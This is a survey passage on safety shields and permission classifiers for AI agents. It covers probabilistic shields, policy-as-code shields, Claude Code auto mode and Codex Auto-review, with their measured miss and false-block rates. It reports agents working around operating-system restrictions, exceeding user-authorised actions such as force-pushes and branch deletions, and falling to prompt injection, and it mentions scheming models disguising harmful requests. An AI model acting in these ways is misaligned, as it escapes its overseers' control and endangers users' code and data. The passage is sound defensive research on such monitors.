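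Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated games, in which an agent had to collect stars near fires, collect stars while avoiding moving ghosts, or keep a racing car off the grass. They compared it with an unshielded learner and with a conventional shield that rounded each sensor reading to yes or no and blocked unsafe actions. Both shields used the same rules and the same learned sensors, which were more than 99 percent accurate. With the probabilistic shield, the agent committed 51 percent fewer violations than with no shield and 25 percent fewer than with the conventional one, and it earned similar or slightly higher reward.

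Half of the violations remained, and sensor errors explain almost none of them, because the reduction with perfect sensors was also about 50 percent. One cause is that the rules did not look far enough ahead. In the racing game, the sensors did not capture the car's inertia, and the conventional shield with perfect sensors led to 18 percent more violations than no shield. In the game with ghosts, Yang and colleagues extended the rules to cover two and then three steps, and normalised violations fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and then 0.57. But the time for one evaluation grew from 0.01 seconds at one step to 0.66 seconds at three and 27 seconds at four. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that future transitions may be cumbersome to specify exactly.

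The shield still lets through some dangerous actions, which may earn reward, so Yang and colleagues also penalised the agent during training by −log(average safety). This penalty is zero for a completely safe agent and grows as average safety falls. With noisy sensors, the shield and the penalty together led to 15.5 percent fewer violations than the shield alone.

### Rules that a language model extracts

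The rules for an office assistant often already exist as prose in a company handbook. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is a shield that turns such documents into temporal logic and checks each action of a web-browsing agent against the relevant rules. It relies on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, for much of this work, so it can err at several steps.

| Step | Who or what does it | Possible error |
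|---|---|---|
| Extract policies from the document | GPT-4o | Overlooks an exception in a footnote |
| Translate each policy into temporal logic | GPT-4o | Turns "before sending" into "after sending" |
| Refine the rules and merge similar ones | GPT-4o, with optional human review | Merges two rules that differ in one word |
| Decide which conditions hold for this action | Language models and moderation tools | Takes an outside address for a colleague's |
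| Write code that checks the rule | The shield's language model | Tests the wrong condition |
| Combine the rules into a verdict | Learned weights | Gives an important rule too little weight |

The formal check compares a rule with a list of conditions marked true or false. Its result is correct if the rule and the list are correct, but the result does not decide the matter alone. Each rule has a learned weight, and the shield computes

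P(act) = e^(total weight of the rules obeyed if the agent acts) / Z

and the same for not acting, where Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1. It allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least ε, a tolerance that the user sets. Suppose an action breaks the only relevant rule and ε is −0.2. If the rule's weight is 2, the difference is −0.76 and the shield blocks the action. If the weight is 0.2, the difference is −0.10 and the action goes through, although the formal check found a violation. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly could cause many false blocks. That is a sensible response to unreliable rules, but it replaces the proof with a score and a threshold.

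ShieldAgent was tested on a new benchmark of about 3,000 recorded runs from 960 instructions on six kinds of website. The unsafe runs came from attacking the agent, either through its memory or through the web pages it visited, and human annotators reviewed every label. ShieldAgent judged 90.4 percent of the runs correctly for memory attacks and 91.7 percent for web-page attacks, about nine points better than asking GPT-4o about every rule in turn. Its false-block rate averaged 4.8 percent, and it identified 90.1 percent of the violated rules. If half of the runs were unsafe, these figures imply that it missed about 13 percent of the unsafe ones.

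The results were worse when the shield had to guide a working agent. Chen and colleagues measured the share of successfully completed tasks that also complied with the policies. On the software platform GitLab, that share rose from 22.8 percent without a shield to 50.7 percent with ShieldAgent, and on a maps site it rose from 67.9 to 80.5 percent.

### Checking the rules before anyone relies on them

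Several systems from 2026 use a language model only to draft the rules, and leave every decision about an action to an ordinary program. The draft must still be correct, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a strict test that requires the prose and its formal translation to agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. It also points out that existing approaches typically use a language model for the translation and do not validate the result.

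In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often such drafts are defective. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a written company policy. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Another required the customer's consent before the agent could look up a flight. Yu and colleagues' program repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline drafts and 13 percent of the retail drafts for defects of this kind. It needed only the rules, a description of the tools and two fixed tables. Of the 79 airline drafts, 10 passed all the checks, as did 5 of the 53 retail drafts.

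These checks find rules that cannot work, but they can miss rules that work and are still wrong, so the researchers also replayed the rules over recordings of the unshielded agent. In one trial domain, this exposed a rule that refused 95.9 percent of the calls in runs where the agent had done its task correctly.

With the surviving rules in place, the share of calls changing a booking or an order that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. Airline task success did not fall, and it rose on some measures. The researchers tested their own company's product, so an independent repetition would be useful. In a separate banking test, the shield blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

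In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a program rejects drafts of the policy code that contain syntax errors, contradictions or rules that have no effect. A language model then compares the remaining draft with the original text. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification, a program that checks it, and a proof that the two agree. The proof would not reveal whether the model misread the policy when it wrote the specification.

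Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, had people review and correct the drafts. Their shield runs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and decides each call by a fixed formula:

allow = (some permission covers the call) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check failed to run)

The shield blocks a call when data is missing. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program follows the policy's formal meaning for every possible history of earlier events. This guarantee holds only if the shield's data matches the real state of the system, every call with consequences passes through the shield, and the reviewed rules express what the company wants.

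The proof guarantees that the permitted set is exact, which was a premise in the water tank example. The design also prevents the agent's wording from affecting the verdict, since the customer's agreement counts only if it is confirmed on a trusted screen. But there is no safe region. The rules cover only the present call and the past, so the shield could still let an assistant cancel a booking it cannot then replace.

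Sankar and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized language models on τ²-bench. Without the shield, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. With it, they executed none. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy still flagged violations in 5.6 percent of them with the shield, compared with 9.7 percent without it. Some of these may involve requirements missing from the formal policy, and some may be the judge's mistakes. The shield also lowered average task success from 72.7 to 68.9 percent.

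The shield reduced success on ordinary tasks much more in a test with deliberate attacks, where its policy allowed the agent only to read data. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9 percent of cases instead of 57.9, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The shield was exact, but its policy was too narrow for the many tasks that require the agent to change something.

The same formal methods can improve the fallback. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program can search for a nearby call, such as spending 40, and prove that the policy permits it. The search repaired 88 of 252 recorded calls that had been blocked because of a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues have so far run it only on recordings.

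*Sapien* (2026) uses policies that specify the permitted sequences of tool calls exactly. When a condition needs judgement, a designer can write it in plain language for a language-model classifier to evaluate. Any guarantee that relies on such a condition depends on the classifier being correct, while the rest of the policy stays exact.

### A proof of where the shield is needed

The learned part can also be the agent itself. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the best five for each. In the first task, Particle World, an agent crosses a small two-dimensional world with obstacles. The five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials each. The researchers then asked a verification program questions of the form

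is there an input x such that (x shows an obstacle just ahead) ∧ (the network chooses "forward" on x)?

A "no" proves that no possible input would make the agent collide, and a "yes" comes with an example of an input that would. All five agents had such inputs. This is consistent with their collision-free trials, because 100 trials without a collision can rule out only collision rates above about 3 percent.

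A shield can prevent these collisions, but checking every action made each decision 31 to 40 times slower in Particle World, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of actions. So Corsi and colleagues looked for situations where the network provably needs no shield. A sampling program divided the possible inputs into regions and labelled each one as probably safe or unsafe. The verification program then checked the probably safe regions and relabelled as unsafe any in which it found a failure. This left about 60,000 small unsafe regions, which the researchers merged into fewer, larger ones to speed up lookup. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

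The shield was now active 29 to 45 percent of the time instead of always, and decisions were 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. Verification took about two hours per agent. In the second task, where a robot finds its way without a map, the slowdown fell from more than 4 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. But the researchers skipped formal verification there to save time, so the only assurance that the unshielded regions are safe is the probability from sampling.

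The full guarantee holds only if the model of the environment and the formula for the harm are correct and the network doesn't change. If the agent keeps learning, somebody has to repeat the verification. The method also works only on networks that a verification program can handle. Corsi and colleagues note that nobody knows how to verify a large language model in this way, so the method can't be used for the office assistant.

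### How many rules fit a permission system

All of these designs need rules that a program can check, so it matters how many of the rules people write can be checked this way. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined the instructions that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These go in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads and interprets. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as a setting that blocks a named command whatever the model decides. Yan asked how many of the written security rules these controls could enforce without extra code.

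From 481 public files, a program extracted 4,661 sentences or lines containing words such as "never" or "must", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. It found a matching control for 144 (16.6 percent).

Yan warns that this figure is too high. The instructions told the classifier to count uncertain cases as matches, and it often counted a rule as enforceable because the rule named a command, even if the control could not express the rest of the rule. Two security practitioners independently labelled 180 of the extracted passages, then settled their disagreements. Judged against their labels, only 35 percent of the classifier's matches were correct, which leaves about 50 of the 144. The classifier had also overlooked about a third of the security rules, so the true number among the extracted passages is nearer 1,160 than 870:

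50 / 1,160 ≈ 4.3%

Yan calculates 4.4 percent, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.7 percent. The figure rises to 14.3 percent under a looser standard that counts any control able to target the command or file at all, so the result depends mostly on what counts as a match. The extraction also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and nobody knows whether the rest are easier or harder to enforce.

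The classifier wrongly matched four kinds of rules. Some depend on a condition, such as publishing a package only when making a release, but the control detects only the publishing command. Others concern content, such as never committing passwords to the shared code, but the controls inspect commands and file names, not file contents. Others depend on meaning or on the state of the system, such as "this program may read a certain value but never change it". The rest restrict where data may flow, for example by allowing only calls to a language model to leave the network.

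A rule with no built-in control may still be possible to formalise. For example, a developer could attach a scanner that searches files for passwords to the agent, but Yan did not count solutions that need extra code.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) allowed extra code and found that programs could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74 percent) for an airline and retail assistant, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Most needed only simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it.

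The kind of agent probably explains much of the difference between the two studies as well. An airline assistant has a few clearly named tools, and "cancel ticket" always means the same thing, whereas a coding agent can type any command, and many commands can have the same effect. Hong and colleagues also had a language model write the medical policy because no suitable one existed, and that policy had the lowest share of enforceable requirements (34 of 57).

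The requirements that they could not enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, an airline assistant may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could instead wait until the customer types the word "compensation". That is easy to check, but it would fail a customer who writes "I want my money back". Hong and colleagues treat replacing a rule with a more easily checked one as an engineering choice. For the household robot, a similar change would replace the rule about property with "never touch anything in the guest room". A program could check that rule against a floor plan, but it wouldn't protect the charger in the hall.

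Their review of 80 safety benchmarks for agents suggests that many researchers never reach this choice. Sixty-one percent of the benchmarks stated no rules for the agent, and another 24 percent gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

### How agents behave behind fixed rules

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how fixed rules affect coding agents. They gave 12 combinations of a model and its surrounding software the same 89 programming tasks under three levels of restriction. The first level had no restrictions, the second removed administrator rights, and the third also limited agents to a fixed list of websites and let them write only to a few folders. The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them, so they discovered a limit only when an action failed.

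At the strictest level, every combination's task completion rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by 16 to 167 percent. Seven tasks had become impossible because they required something the policy forbids. The researchers had confirmed that the other 82 had a permitted solution.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
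| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 records. The agent rarely gave up and instead worked around the restrictions by building blocked software from its source code or finding substitute data. These workarounds accounted for almost all of the increase in costs, which roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84 percent on one task but fell from 90 to 29 percent on the other.

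The benchmark measures how much restrictions hinder agents, not how much harm they prevent. With three attempts per task, the differences between individual agents are also uncertain. Still, the agents' persistence matters for learned shields. In runs where the network limit stopped an agent at least once, it did so about ten times on average. An operating system refuses the tenth forbidden request as reliably as the first, so retrying only wastes time and money, but with a classifier each retry is another chance for a forbidden request to get through.

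Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the explanation, agents repeated blocked calls less often and successfully corrected 48 actions instead of 34, and four of the five models completed more tasks. Their shield could safely reveal the rule because its verdict depends on trusted records, so an agent that knows the rule still has to satisfy it.

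## What deployed coding agents show

A coding agent edits a developer's files and runs commands, so one wrong command can delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every command and file change. Learned shields now do much of this approval. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Both are post-shields. The agent proposes an action, and a language model decides whether to allow it, unless an exact rule has already decided.

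The companies built these shields because people approve almost every permission request or turn the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python", and such a command can do nearly anything. A learned shield for coding agents therefore replaces an inattentive person or no check at all, rather than a verified shield.

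### How auto mode reaches a verdict

In one case from Anthropic's own incident log, a developer types "clean up old branches", and Claude Code proposes a command that deletes several branches (separate lines of work) from the server the whole team shares.

The developer or an administrator can write exact rules that apply before the classifier runs. Deny rules block matching commands, and ask rules always prompt the user. Anthropic recommends deny rules for anything that must never run.

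Allow rules are applied next. They let tools that can only read or search run without further checks, along with narrow commands the developer has approved in advance, such as one that runs the tests. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder unchecked because, according to Anthropic, the developer can review those edits afterwards using version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

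Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model with written instructions. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it lets the action pass, the action runs at once. If it flags the action, the second stage has the model reason about the same material before answering, and that answer determines whether the action runs. The system uses slow reasoning only on the few actions that look suspicious.

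The command that deletes the shared branches would reach the classifier, and Anthropic designed auto mode to block it. The request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the developer may have meant only the branches on his own computer.

Hard denials are the highest-ranked rules in the classifier's instructions, and nothing the user types can lift them. Anthropic added them after the launch, and the built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Soft denials rank below them and cover destructive acts such as force-pushing, which overwrites the history of shared code. A configured exception or a direct request for that exact action can lift a soft denial. For example, a user can authorise a force-push by typing "force-push this branch", but not with a general request such as "clean up the repo".

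The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not read the agent's own explanations or the results of earlier commands. This goes some way towards restoring a premise of the water tank's proof, that the agent must not influence the verdict except by choosing which action to propose. An agent that could explain itself might write that a deletion was safe because the user had already agreed to it. Leaving out results also keeps away instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or a web page, a technique called prompt injection. (A separate program scans those results for the main agent and adds a warning if something looks like an attack.)

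The restricted view hides some relevant information from the classifier. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a list or invented its number. When Anthropic let the classifier also read explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions. When it read only the actions, it missed fewer dangerous ones than with the restricted view but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

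By autumn 2026 Anthropic had given the classifier slightly more information. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it now receives the state of that work, and before an upload of code, it receives information on whether the destination is public. It also reads CLAUDE.md, the file of project instructions that Yan studied, so a line such as "never force push" now influences the classifier as well as the agent, though the classifier may still misjudge when the rule applies.

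### How Auto-review guards the edge of a sandbox

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area whose limits the software enforces exactly. By default, it can read files, change files in chosen folders and run local commands, but it cannot use the network. Commands within those limits run without review. An agent that needs more access must submit a request, which Auto-review sends to a second Codex agent whose only job is to approve or deny it and give a reason. Trębacz and colleagues separated the two jobs because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat the boundary as another obstacle.

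OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look at files itself, though it rarely does. It could therefore check whether a computing job belongs to the user, which auto mode's classifier could not. But anything the agent has written, or an attacker has planted in a file, can also reach the reviewer.

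The sandbox enforces the limits that can be stated as exact rules, much as the written rules do in the combined systems of the previous section. The learned reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it can't catch an agent that wrecks the project's own files.

### What the error figures measure

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at the company, 52 real actions in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

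| Auto mode | False-block rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate. If ten of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous, the first stage alone would stop about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. Both stages together would stop 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts roughly one more missed dangerous action to avoid about 810 needless blocks.

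The 17 percent miss rate corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The 6.6 percent does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. If errors are independent, at least one miss becomes more likely than not after four dangerous proposals at a 17 percent miss rate, after two at 30 percent, and after eight at 9 percent.

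Anthropic's 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is absent. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to compare designs, which weakens it as a test of the finished product. A larger set would be hard to build, because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to catch it.

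In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. In other cases it applied an earlier approval to a new action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

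For Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues published these results:

| Test of Auto-review | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overreaching actions that it denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt-injection cases that it denied | 99.3% |
| Test runs in which it would have denied at least one action | 96.1% |
| Real requests, already approved by users, that it approved | 99.1% |

The post doesn't give the number of cases for any of these tests, so nobody outside OpenAI can compute a confidence interval. The prompt-injection figure covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, it fell to 90.2 percent, mostly because the reviewer rated the added cases too minor to block, a rating the researchers often agreed with. The test in the third row is lenient because a single denial anywhere in a run counts as a success.

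OpenAI's Auto-review missed about 10 percent of overreaching actions and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17 percent, but these rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI generated its test cases, while Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions. Auto mode missed only 5.7 percent of generated leaks, so the choice of cases can change one shield's miss rate threefold.

The false-block rates are not directly comparable either. Auto-review denied 0.9 percent of requests to leave the sandbox, or 0.07 percent of all actions, compared with auto mode's 0.4 percent. But most of Codex's actions run inside the sandbox without review, so they cannot be falsely blocked. OpenAI also used requests that users had all approved. Since users approve nearly everything, some of the 0.9 percent may have been dangerous requests that the reviewer was right to deny.

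### What follows a denial

Both shields return the reason for a denial and tell the agent to look for a safer route instead of working around the block. A false block then usually costs one retry, not a whole session. OpenAI illustrated the process with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex:

- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
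- After the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody. The snapshot does not show whether any of the 713 approved requests were dangerous, so the miss rate is unknown. It also does not show how many of the 7 denials were correct.

Both companies also interrupt an agent after repeated denials. Auto mode returns control to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is present, the process ends. Codex aborts the current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. The limit of three catches an agent that keeps trying to get past one obstacle, and the larger limit catches one whose denied attempts are spread among permitted actions.

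If auto mode's false blocks were independent, three in a row would almost never happen, but twenty would accumulate after about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could stop needlessly. Even with a limit of three blocks in a row, a dangerous agent would get at least one of three attempts through 43 percent of the time, assuming a 17 percent miss rate and independent errors.

Independence is a rough assumption, but a classifier can give different verdicts on the same case. The coding tool Cursor has a similar shield, also called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe cases that their classifier allowed six times and blocked four. They treat this as a sign that the instructions are unclear, and tighten them. Their classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption.

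Claude Code and Codex both let the user overrule a denial by choosing the action from a list of recent denials for another try. Codex sends the retried action through the reviewer again, and the reviewer can deny it a second time if its policy does not let the user lift that kind of denial. If auto mode's classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action. Codex treats a reviewer timeout differently from a denial, and tells the agent that the delay does not prove the action unsafe.

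### The comparison with human approval

As a last resort, auto mode falls back on human approval, which it was built to replace. To test how well that approval works, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session in a test environment, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode stopped 937 (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

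| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Having the same people check commands after auto mode would have added little, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed.

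The artificial setting probably made people careless. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone paid to finish a coding exercise has little reason to suspect a command in it. A developer working on a live customer database might read more closely. Auto mode's 89 percent may also overstate how well it normally performs, because the commands were clearly dangerous, while its usual mistake is to misjudge consent. Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, each shown to about 50 people, auto mode's result would rest on little more than 20 independent cases.

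Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the study in the same post where it announced auto mode as the default. In that post, it reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes.

Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is very large, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. In real use, people approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, which suggests people review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

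An independent survey of how 203 developers supervise coding agents supports part of this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not. The respondents came from social media and a paid survey platform and described their behavior from memory, but they had no stake in auto mode's success.

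Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A language model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to its use, and the grader was itself a model. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 4,000 auto mode sessions. With the same percentages, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 96 auto mode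 sessions, making auto mode worse overall. Anthropic did not publish the totals needed to rule this out.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using the new mode in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while unattended automated runs started in manual mode.

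### Tests from outside

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result so far. The researchers wrote 128 prompts for running and maintaining software systems, each with a clear goal but an unclear scope or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous ones (confidence interval 74 to 87 percent). One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not review, even though an edit can have the same effect as a command the classifier would have stopped.

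Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, the miss rate was still 70.3 percent and the false-block rate was 31.9 percent. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload. Their prompts were requests with unclear limits, which accounted for most of the misses in Anthropic's own data. The test therefore shows how auto mode handles its hardest cases, which would be far less common in ordinary work. It also dates from April, before Anthropic's later changes to the classifier.

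Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, looked at harm that the text of a command does not reveal. A developer might ask an agent to delete old build files and rebuild the program, and the usual command for this runs instructions stored in the project. Those instructions might delete only the build files in one project but also delete the source code in another. Because the command is the same, a classifier that reads only the conversation and the command has to give the same verdict in both cases unless the conversation differs in some other way.

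They ran auto mode on 682 tasks with various kinds of harm and on 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage.

| System | Harmful outcomes, 682 tasks | Harmful outcomes, 102 tasks with hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Auto mode prevented only a little harm. The difference on the hidden-harm tasks was nine tasks out of 102, with one run per task, so it could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also used different models from the real product, with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The baseline without approval ran in different surrounding software. The figures therefore reflect auto mode's rules and structure more than the shield that Anthropic's customers use.

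The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network access, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then judges those effects against the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. For every task with hidden harm, the researchers built a harmless twin with the same request and command. The approving model blocked 61.8 percent of the twins when it had the whole conversation but no record of effects, and 1.0 percent when it also had the record. Ray's result allows for this kind of gain from extra information.

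Caper cannot undo an effect that leaves the copy, such as a sent e-mail or a change on a remote server, so its designers had to cut off the network to make the rollback complete. A program may also behave differently on its next run. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried to deceive Caper. The researchers left Codex's Auto-review out of their comparison because it does not check inside the workspace, where most of the harm in their tasks happens.

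Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run the one test that compared the two products directly. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models with no shield, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. For the OpenAI model, Auto-review cut the attackers' success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. The results therefore reflect the underlying models more than the shields.

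Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If each scenario counts as one independent case, the upper bound on the success rate is about 4 percent. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a major security disaster for coding agents that year, wrote that he would like to see more independent confirmation. OpenAI has also changed Auto-review since the test. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one update, on 5 August, that introduced safer review settings for models with strong hacking skills.

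OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and policy, but Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded permission such defences leave open, therefore had to test auto mode inside Claude Code. Auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried when the instruction came from the user's own message. This fits Anthropic's rule that a direct request can lift a soft denial, and shows how much the verdict depends on what the user typed.

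Red-teamers, people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses, found dangerous actions that each shield let through. Anthropic reports that strengthening auto mode afterwards cut its miss rate on one set of attacks from 12 to 7 percent.

### What the companies promise

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and they do not expect systems of this kind ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They also say it does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

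That advice seems to conflict with the study of 1,053 testers, who stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Both can hold if the person reviews only a few important changes and knows that they are important, since the testers faced a stream of routine requests and had no reason to single one out. With ask rules, a developer can require a question before every release and let auto mode handle the rest. Anthropic had already conceded in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

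OpenAI (2026) reports that it combines Auto-review with several exact controls in its own work. Administrators require Codex to run inside the sandbox, a network policy allows expected sites and blocks some others, and fixed rules block particular dangerous commands or require approval for them. The company also logs Codex's activity, including the requests that Auto-review approved, so staff can look for any it should have rejected. When a security tool raises an alert, another AI system reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team.
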